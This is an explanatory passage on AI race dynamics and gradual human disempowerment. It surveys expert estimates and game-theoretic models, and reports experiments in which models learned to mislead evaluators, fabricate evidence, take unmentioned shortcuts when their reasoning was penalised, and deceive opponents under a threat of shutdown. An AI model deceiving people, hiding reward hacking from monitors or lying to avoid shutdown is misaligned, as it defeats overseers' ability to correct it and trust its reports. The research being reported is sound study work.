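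Another reply in the paper's defence was that institutions, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions as much as they direct them. AI aligned with an institution might therefore preserve it at people's expense. Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI with something like a charity's mission statement would be dangerous, but he expected powerful people to notice before their own organisations disempowered them.

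Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was torn. He proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people won't make them wise. He thought Christiano was wrong to treat a person's ending up unhappy or dead as proof that their AI was misaligned. Someone may want to survive and also want nobody to question their beliefs, and an AI can't always satisfy both. Byrnes added that a few wise people may not be enough to end a race, since it continues if half of the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to it and the other half refuse.

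Under Christiano's definition of intent alignment, an AI can be aligned even if it obeys an owner who ignores its honest warning. So Christiano's answer to Critch doesn't remove the danger Byrnes describes. That danger is much less relevant to the 2021 story, where people act on every warning they can understand.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argued that the most convincing versions of the risk either rely on misalignment or leave a small group of humans in power. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Only dozens of people control the leading countries and AI companies. If those people had truthful AI assistants, Davidson saw no clear reason why they would keep competing to the point of losing everything.

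Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that owning capital would protect anyone. They cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. It also counts against the savings calculation's assumption of equal returns, because the landowners' wealth did not keep pace with new industries.

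Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the paper's argument. In it, AI systems don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned. About 20 leading companies compete to sell assistants, and many customers prefer ones that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and those who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he doubted that such mild misalignment would last once millions of AI systems were working to fix it. As in Shah's analysis, the disaster in this version requires both competition and misalignment.

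Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, questioned whether the decline would be smooth, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the problem and omit the opposition that new technologies provoke. Society might change abruptly before powerful AI arrives, because people expect it. That makes an unopposed decline less likely, but conflict could also give governments new reasons to race.

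### What the estimates measure

Several people have put numbers on these possibilities, but the numbers refer to different events.

| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2021 | Two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humans involuntarily go extinct, this century | 10% or more |
| Critch, 2021 | One AI system or group takes over the world | About 3% at most |
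| Critch, 2024 | Humanity gradually cedes control to AI and goes extinct as a result | 50% |
| Davidson | All humans lose power although technical alignment is solved | A tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment |

Critch stated his 2021 figures as bets, saying he would buy the first at 10% and sell the second at 3%. He said both were well below his estimates from about three years earlier because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. His 10% doesn't exactly match the 2021 story, in which people keep strengthening their controls and may survive, though without power.

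His 2024 estimate comes from *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, where he also gave a 35% chance of extinction from a sudden loss of control. He counted the two risks separately, so they add up to an 85% chance of extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as placing 40 percentage points of the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040, but another copy of the post gives 44.

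*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) covers a wider range of opinion but doesn't settle the dispute. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance what would be to blame if AI caused an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. The choices were a single hostile superintelligence, each of the two parts of Christiano's 2019 account, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

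The survey took place before Critch or Christiano published their 2021 stories, so neither story was an option. Part I of the 2019 account is the closest to Christiano's story, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett described it as a permanent loss of only "some influence over the future". War was the only option that mentioned conflict between humans, and it required deliberate attacks, which don't occur in the Production Web.

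The median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These are probabilities given that a catastrophe has happened, so comparing them with Critch's 10% requires multiplying them by the overall chance of catastrophe. For someone who put that chance at 20%, an answer of 12.5% would mean a 2.5% chance that the scenario occurs.

Individual answers varied widely. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

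## What formal race models say about deploying unaudited systems

Shulman expected great powers to stop if they got honest warnings of a coming catastrophe from their AI systems, while Critch thought rivals might reach one through steps that each looked worthwhile. Researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which outcome to expect under stated assumptions about what each side would gain or lose.

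### A game between two rivals

Suppose two countries each choose between auditing their AI systems and deploying them unaudited. Auditing means holding a system back until people understand it themselves. It doesn't include checks by other AI systems, which everyone in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* already has.

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a country that deploys unaudited systems while its rival audits gains a lead worth 10, and the rival gets 0. If both deploy or both audit, they tie and get 5 each. Unaudited systems may also cause a catastrophe that subtracts *L* = 100 from each side's payoff, whichever side deployed them. The chance of this is *p* if one side deploys and *q* if both do.

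| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff | *p* = 3%, *q* = 5% | *p* = 6%, *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Audit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deploy | Audit | 10 − *pL* | 7 | 4 |
| Audit | Deploy | −*pL* | −3 | −6 |
| Deploy | Deploy | 5 − *qL* | 0 | −5 |

If its rival audits, a country does better by deploying when 10 − *pL* is more than 5, so *p* must be below 5%. If its rival deploys, the country does better by deploying too when 5 − *qL* is more than −*pL*, so its own systems must add less than 5 percentage points to the risk.

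With *p* = 3% and *q* = 5%, deploying is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore deploy and get 0, although each would have got 5 if both had audited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

With *p* = 6% and *q* = 10%, a country does better by auditing if it expects its rival to audit. If it expects its rival to deploy, it still does better by deploying, since −5 is slightly better than −6. Mutual auditing and mutual deployment are therefore both stable. With these payoffs, a country should audit if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will, so each side needs assurance about the other, but neither has to be forced to audit.

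The second case depends on the two countries' risks overlapping. If their systems failed independently, a 6% risk from each would make *q* about 11.6%. The second country would then add 5.6 points of risk, and auditing would be best whatever the rival did. Overlap is plausible if both countries train their systems the same way. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research and draws people away from it, which would raise *q*. At *q* = 12%, a country facing a rival that deployed would get −7 by deploying and −6 by auditing.

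*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision whether to wait, and even an enormous disaster deters nobody. In the two-country game, it cancels out only when the rival will deploy anyway and a second deployment adds no risk (*q* = *p*). Deploying then beats auditing by 5, however large *L* is. If the rival audits, *L* still matters, because a country that deploys creates the danger itself. The argument is therefore strongest for a country already convinced that its rivals won't stop.

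### When clean reports lower the perceived risk

Countries can act only on the risk they perceive, and in the 2021 story the reports show very little.

Suppose officials begin with the second case. They think there is a 60% chance that their systems are dangerous. If the systems are dangerous, they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if one country deploys and about 17% if both do, which gives *p* = 6% and *q* = 10%. They also expect dangerous systems already in limited use to cause visible trouble in half of all years. After a year without trouble, they use Bayes' rule to lower the 60% to 43%. The perceived *p* falls to 4.3% and *q* to 7.1%. Deploying against a rival that audits now looks worth 5.7 instead of 4, so deploying looks better than auditing whatever the rival does, and both countries deploy.

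If dangerous systems would have hidden any trouble, a year without visible trouble was just as likely whether the systems were dangerous or not, so officials should have kept their estimate at 60%. They believe the payoff from mutual deployment is about −2, but it is still −5.

More years without an incident make the problem worse. As the perceived risk approaches zero, both countries deploying looks worth 5, the same as both auditing. The rivals then see no reason to negotiate a binding agreement, whereas in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma they know they would gain from one.

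Inspectors therefore have to assure each country that the other is not deploying and find out whether the reports about the systems are true. The assurance alone would be enough in the second case if both countries understood the risk. But two countries that trust the same false reports could know everything about each other's conduct and still both deploy. A country also cannot infer anything about *p* or *q* from even an accurate forecast of what it would lose by stopping alone.

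*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also makes the outcome depend on how bad states think a catastrophe would be and on the capability gap between them. If both states fear a catastrophe less than being overtaken, they race, even if they admit that the race will probably end in ruin. In Christiano's 2021 story, the machines whose safety is in doubt help determine how much people fear them.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

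*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how cautious to be, not just whether to audit. The paper's third author is the same Shulman who later disagreed with Critch.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

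Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win at the same safety level. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

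so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A large *μ* lowers it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, but the runner-up limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose the leader has a capability lead of Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up could overtake only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and that level is very low in a close race.

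With *μ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge raises the risk here because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. However, when skill matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

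Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and they put more into speed when the industry is more fragmented. If the market is large enough, they race even though they expect to lose on average from building the technology.

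Disaster can be likely even with only two main rivals, as in the 2021 story. A country that used only systems people could check would give up much of the boom, which corresponds to a small *μ*. At *μ* = 0.5, two teams with full enmity and no information would have a 75% chance of disaster. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know exactly how much danger they are accepting, while people in the story believe they have been careful.

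### When safer technology raises the total risk

In the two-country game, suppose engineers halve the risks from unaudited systems, reducing *p* from 6% to 3% and *q* from 10% to 5%. Countries that had been auditing would now deploy unaudited systems. The chance of catastrophe would rise from zero to 5%, and each country's payoff would fall from 5 to 0.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found this effect, which they call risk compensation, in a richer model of two states. Each state's knowledge of a technology grows randomly. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win a decisive advantage but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

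In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always use it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can avoid using it. Above 20%, the leader can avoid it too, and if the other state catches up, both use only the weaker version. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. These figures describe the safest stable outcome, so rivals that coordinated badly could do worse.

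Past a certain point, further improvements do reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues found that this point comes sooner when enmity is high, since bitter rivals would have used the dangerous version anyway. They also found that a state slightly behind a hated rival can be more reckless than one that has caught up, because it can win only by skimping on safety.

The repairs in Christiano's story have a similar effect because they lead people to rely on the systems more. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the improvements are real and the states know how much danger remains. People who instead mistake hidden faults for repaired ones could take on much more risk than they intend.

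### Rivals who can watch and respond

In the two-country game, each country chooses once. If they play repeatedly, each can punish the other for deploying, which can make auditing stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country audits as long as the other does, deploys forever after any breach, and values each round at 90% of the one before. With *p* = 3% and *q* = 5%, a country that cheats gets 7 instead of 5 in the first round, then 0 instead of 5 in every later round. It gains 2 and loses the equivalent of 45 in first-round value, so auditing is stable. But if the rival took 12 rounds to notice, cheating would be slightly better than auditing. This calculation ignores the chance that a catastrophe ends the game early, and a lead that settled the contest for good would leave no later rounds for punishment.

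Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out a continuous version. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. If the risk is a constant *λ* whenever development is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

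- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a safe pace is stable and a permanent race is not.

These cases resemble those in the two-country game, except that firms below the lower limit would rather both race than both hold back. They make more money that way because they count a disaster only as lost profits, though everyone else may be worse off.

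In the middle range, firms can end up racing even though they would all earn more at a safe pace. In one example, firms that start level earn about 16% more if they all keep to a safe pace than if they all race. But a firm slightly ahead loses about 1.5% if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it has no reason to slow down unless it expects its rival to respond.

Restraint is harder if firms see each other's capabilities only when products come out, because one firm can build up a lead before the other reacts. In part of the middle range, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay in seeing each other's progress is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within firms could shorten this delay.

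In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information increases the risk. Teams in that model choose once and can't respond to each other, so information only reveals how close the race is. In a repeated contest, it also exposes cheating. Results vary even among models that focus on knowledge of capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that public information can be less risky than private information. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, although those that discover they are close cut safety drastically.

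Faster detection doesn't always help either. An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. But when firms only moderately trust each other to be rational, learning somewhat faster can lead each to wait for the other to stop first. If they learn faster still, stopping becomes safe again.

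Detection may also become less useful during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing AI but keep adding computing power. In its example, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. This leaves the other country less time to respond, so deterring a breach takes more monitoring. By month 18.9, that monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Cooperation could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it couldn't begin if monitoring cost twice as much. Even while cooperation is possible, mutual racing is also a stable outcome.

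Gan chose these numbers as an illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that countries can buy better detection, which governments in the 2021 story eventually can't do.

### What the models leave out

Simple race models leave out the many rounds of a real rivalry, and Fudenberg and Koh show how much that matters. None of the fully worked models above captures the gradual loss of understanding in Christiano's story. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states learn more about the technology as they wait, until they can use it without any risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research keeps advancing whatever the firms do. In both models, the players also know what the risk is.

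In the story, a country that deploys now and plans to audit later may no longer be able to audit when the time comes. Punishing a rival by deploying in return would also be more dangerous than in these models, because both countries might be unable to reverse their deployments.

Many models also give players little reason to deploy except to win, whereas people in the 2021 story benefit from deployment in other ways too. Suppose deployment brings a country an extra benefit of 2, whatever its rival does. With *p* = 6% and *q* = 10%, deploying against a rival that audits is now worth 6 instead of 4. Mutual auditing is therefore no longer stable, and both countries deploy and each get −3.

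A country with no rival would still audit, since skipping the audit would carry an expected loss of 6 for a benefit of 2. But if clean reports convinced it that the risk was below 2%, it too would deploy without an audit.

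## What experiments show about training on results and about competition

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* depends on two claims that researchers can test on much smaller systems. The first is that a system trained on judgments of its results learns to make those results look good. The second, which needs its own evidence, is that competition makes this worse.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that if hidden goals and reward hacking were real issues, "we're probably gonna get clear experimental evidence in advance." Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. His remark was about training, not competition. It also implies that a long run of failed attempts to produce these problems in the laboratory would count against his account.

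### Human feedback and convincing mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that is now mainly of historical interest, because its models were small and its setup had faults. The researchers trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One was trained to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model. The other was trained to write programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which stood in for the checks people usually make.

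Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge the outputs, with a bonus for correct verdicts. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. People approved a larger share of the outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

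The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed in a way evaluators could easily see.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of the question-answering result to the experimental setup. The reward model never received the passage that the question was about. The model in training received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Since neither model could determine which answer was right, training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

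Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering setups with a newer model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they found the original setup had cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

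The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training in 2024. Its faulty setup resembles the later part of Christiano's story in that the judge lacked the facts it needed. But the machines in the story know more than their judges, whereas this model was guessing too. Under the same handicap, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike the older model's, did not fall as the reward rose.

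*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. Training on human feedback increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace task, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements that give a false impression. Someone who only checked whether each statement was true would miss the last kind.

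### Rewarding persuasion alone

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence. The experiment used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. An AI prosecutor argued for a conviction over three turns, and an AI juror gave a probability of convicting after each turn. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, another AI model could count the claims the prosecutor made up.

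Wei and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors. Before training, they raised a sceptical juror's probability of convicting by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Qwen3-4B made up evidence in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a sceptical one. This fits Hochberg's model, in which cheating is most attractive when honest work is unlikely to reach the target.

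The prosecutors also made up more claims when asked to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice, two tasks they had not been trained on.

Logical arguments were linked to larger changes in the juror's view, but misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly linked to success. The reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was honest.

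It is less clear whether the prosecutors were misaligned by Christiano's test, which was whether they were doing things they could easily tell their operators didn't want. As training went on, they became worse at recognising made-up claims, even when Wei and colleagues asked about the claims outside the trial, so some of the claims they made up look like confusion. But when the instructions listed the forbidden tactics, the models sometimes used them even though their written reasoning showed they knew the tactics were forbidden.

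Wei and colleagues tried several repairs:

- Describing the forbidden tactics and training on honest examples helped at first. The effect faded once the models trained for persuasion again.
- Teaching the models to spot invented evidence gave them nearly perfect accuracy at spotting it, but they used almost as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.
- A penalty for each forbidden tactic reduced the number of such tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. It worked better against coercion than against distortion.

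The penalty's success is evidence against the claim that correction always teaches concealment. But the AI model that applied the penalty also did the auditing, so some of the apparent improvement could be misconduct that it failed to recognise. The penalty also depended on a complete list of the evidence, and people in the 2021 story gradually lose that kind of information.

With the penalty, training improved the prosecutors' persuasiveness by only about 26%, far less than training without it. This loss of persuasiveness from requiring honesty is a small, measured example of an alignment tax. Adding honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced the loss. The larger prosecutor then became 49% more persuasive while using 61% fewer forbidden tactics. No prosecutor had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company would accept such a loss if its competitors did not.

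### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

Google found a case in which a fix seems to have changed a model's account of its work more than the work itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

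During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the rise in those features reflects an equal rise in actual shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end it would take 126, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by a tenth. A developer who searched the reasoning for words about hacking would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

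This resembles the factory in Christiano's story, whose audits improve although its revenue does not. The penalty lowered the model's score for writing about a shortcut, but the model could still score well by taking one without mentioning it.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway. The first run was small and not part of any production model. The model may also have stopped using certain words without trying to hide what it did.

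Google's engineers could see the problem because they could compare the reasoning with the solutions. The company cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The evidence about finished models is more encouraging. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Competition between the two companies has therefore not prevented them from reducing the cheating that evaluators can measure. The lower measured rate could mean that the models cheat less or that they hide it better. Google's training run shows why evaluators need to examine a model's work as well as its account of that work.

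### Models trained to win customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) added competition to training. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each item. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the version they preferred, and the model then trained on the winner. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

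Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. These are the percentages it flagged before training and after the variant that used comments:

| Behavior | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
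| Encouraging harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms, and some of the large percentage increases that El and Zou report started from very low rates. For example, their 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

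The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter while the posts became slightly more popular. Llama had started with the highest rate of disinformation there.

El and Zou describe the harm as a tradeoff for competitive success, but harm sometimes rose sharply with little gain in success. When trained only on winning sales pitches, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often, yet it beat its untrained version in barely more than half of their contests. The paper's summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3% increase in disinformation from Qwen. That Qwen model gained only 2.4 percentage points over an even split, and the Llama model produced 26.2% more disinformation, so both models still gained votes and produced more disinformation.

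The simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones in the one case El and Zou checked. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

The more serious limitation is that El and Zou compared models before and after training, but not with and without competition. Both versions of each message came from the same model. A monopoly that wanted more persuasive advertisements could train a model the same way, by testing pairs of drafts and keeping the winners. The prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' experiment had no competitor and still learned to make things up.

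*Moloch's Bargain* is therefore mostly further evidence that training on an audience's approval can increase misleading content. To measure the effect of competition, researchers could train two groups of models with the same task and scoring, and give only one group a rival. They would also have to let developers choose how much to spend on honesty, since competition in the 2021 story mainly affects the people who decide what to deploy.

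### AI agents with something to lose

*Lying to Win* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of competition, because it varies what models are told about the stakes of a game. With no stakes, none of the three models deceived its human opponent. When the instructions defined what counted as losing, deception was rare, at 1.28% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.32% for Qwen-3-235B. Under a threat of shutdown, the rates rose to 26.72% and 42.00%. GPT-4o's rate was zero in all three conditions.

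The prospect of losing barely changed the models' behavior in this experiment, while the threat of shutdown greatly changed the behavior of two of them. Competitive pressure in the 2021 story includes the fear of becoming militarily irrelevant, which is more like the threat of shutdown than losing a game. But the models were responding to a few words in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have learned from long training against a rival. A developer with no competitors could also threaten a model with shutdown.

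In other games, AI agents deceive each other without being encouraged to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents competed in a simulated environment and announced what they would do next. Their announcements were false 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie, and 65% of the time when they had permission. In most of the extra lies, an agent named one target and attacked another. Some of the false announcements may have been changes of plan, since the experiment counted an announcement as false whenever the next move didn't match it.

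More deception does not necessarily bring more success. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for work. They deceived frequently even when the instructions did not mention deception, and explicit permission made GPT-5's bids more deceptive without helping agents to win. In contests with several turns, one group of high-performing models won 80% of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. These agents could not revise their strategies between contests. The paper, subtitled "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins", reaches the opposite conclusion for agents that could.

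If that holds more generally, the danger comes more from repeated selection by results than from competition itself. Rivalry would then matter because it provides a constant supply of contests to learn from, which would make the second claim a version of the first. Neither experiment removed the rivals to measure how much deception would remain.

### People in a laboratory race

In the 2021 story, people decide whether to keep using the machines, so experiments on people are also relevant. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online to play companies developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 people.

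In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or the two shared it if they were level. But the more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

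Races lasted nine rounds on average. If both players always chose Safe, each could expect about 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Participants still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment, and neither came true. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

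When the researchers explored the data afterwards, they also found that the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, it raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8. People would behave this way if they were willing to hold back only as long as the other side did, as in the assurance version of the two-country game.

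The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the same analysis points slightly the other way, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

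Every participant had a rival, so this experiment does not compare racing with working alone either. Reckless players could lose only their own earnings, whereas a government in Christiano's story endangers everyone. Players could also see exactly how much risk they and their rivals had built up. The results are better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, even when doing so is likely to cost them money, than that having a rival makes them reckless in the first place.

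## How firms and governments have behaved under competition

One reader of *Another (outer) alignment failure story* thought it resembled the run-up to the 2007–08 financial crisis. The reader wrote that the story would read much the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI". Even the specialists admitted that they didn't fully understand those products, and few people cared while the profits lasted.

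The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official US inquiry, later questioned bankers and regulators about their decisions, so its findings are a good test of the comparison. But its members disagreed about the causes. According to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*, only the six Democrats among the ten members endorsed the final report.

### Securities that nobody had examined

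Before the crisis, lenders made home loans and sold many of them to Wall Street firms. The firms bundled the loans into securities, which paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. They repackaged pieces of those securities into new ones called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Credit rating agencies, which grade how safe an investment is, gave many of these products their top grade, triple-A.

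The Commission found that financial institutions traded mortgage securities they had not examined, "did not care to examine, or knew to be defective." Major firms sampled the loans they bought and learned that a significant share fell short of the required standards. They sold the resulting securities anyway, and did not disclose the problem to investors in the prospectuses the Commission reviewed.

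Firms also relied on mathematical models that, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *FCIC Final Report*, assumed successful loans in one region would offset losses in another. Suppose that five regional housing markets each have a 10% chance of a slump. The chance of all five slumping at once is 1 in 100,000 if the slumps are independent, but 10% if the markets always slump together. When house prices fell, borrowers with risky loans defaulted in large numbers across the country. Similarly, monitoring a machine with a hundred cameras instead of one adds little protection if the machine can corrupt them all.

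Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG were among the biggest losers because they had believed the models and kept the securities that looked safest. They had misjudged their own holdings, whatever they told their customers.

This supports the claim in Christiano's story that people will keep using something they don't understand while its measured results are good. Bankers judged by their profits and investors by the ratings, much as the client in the story judges by her account balance.

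### Rivals, pay and other motives

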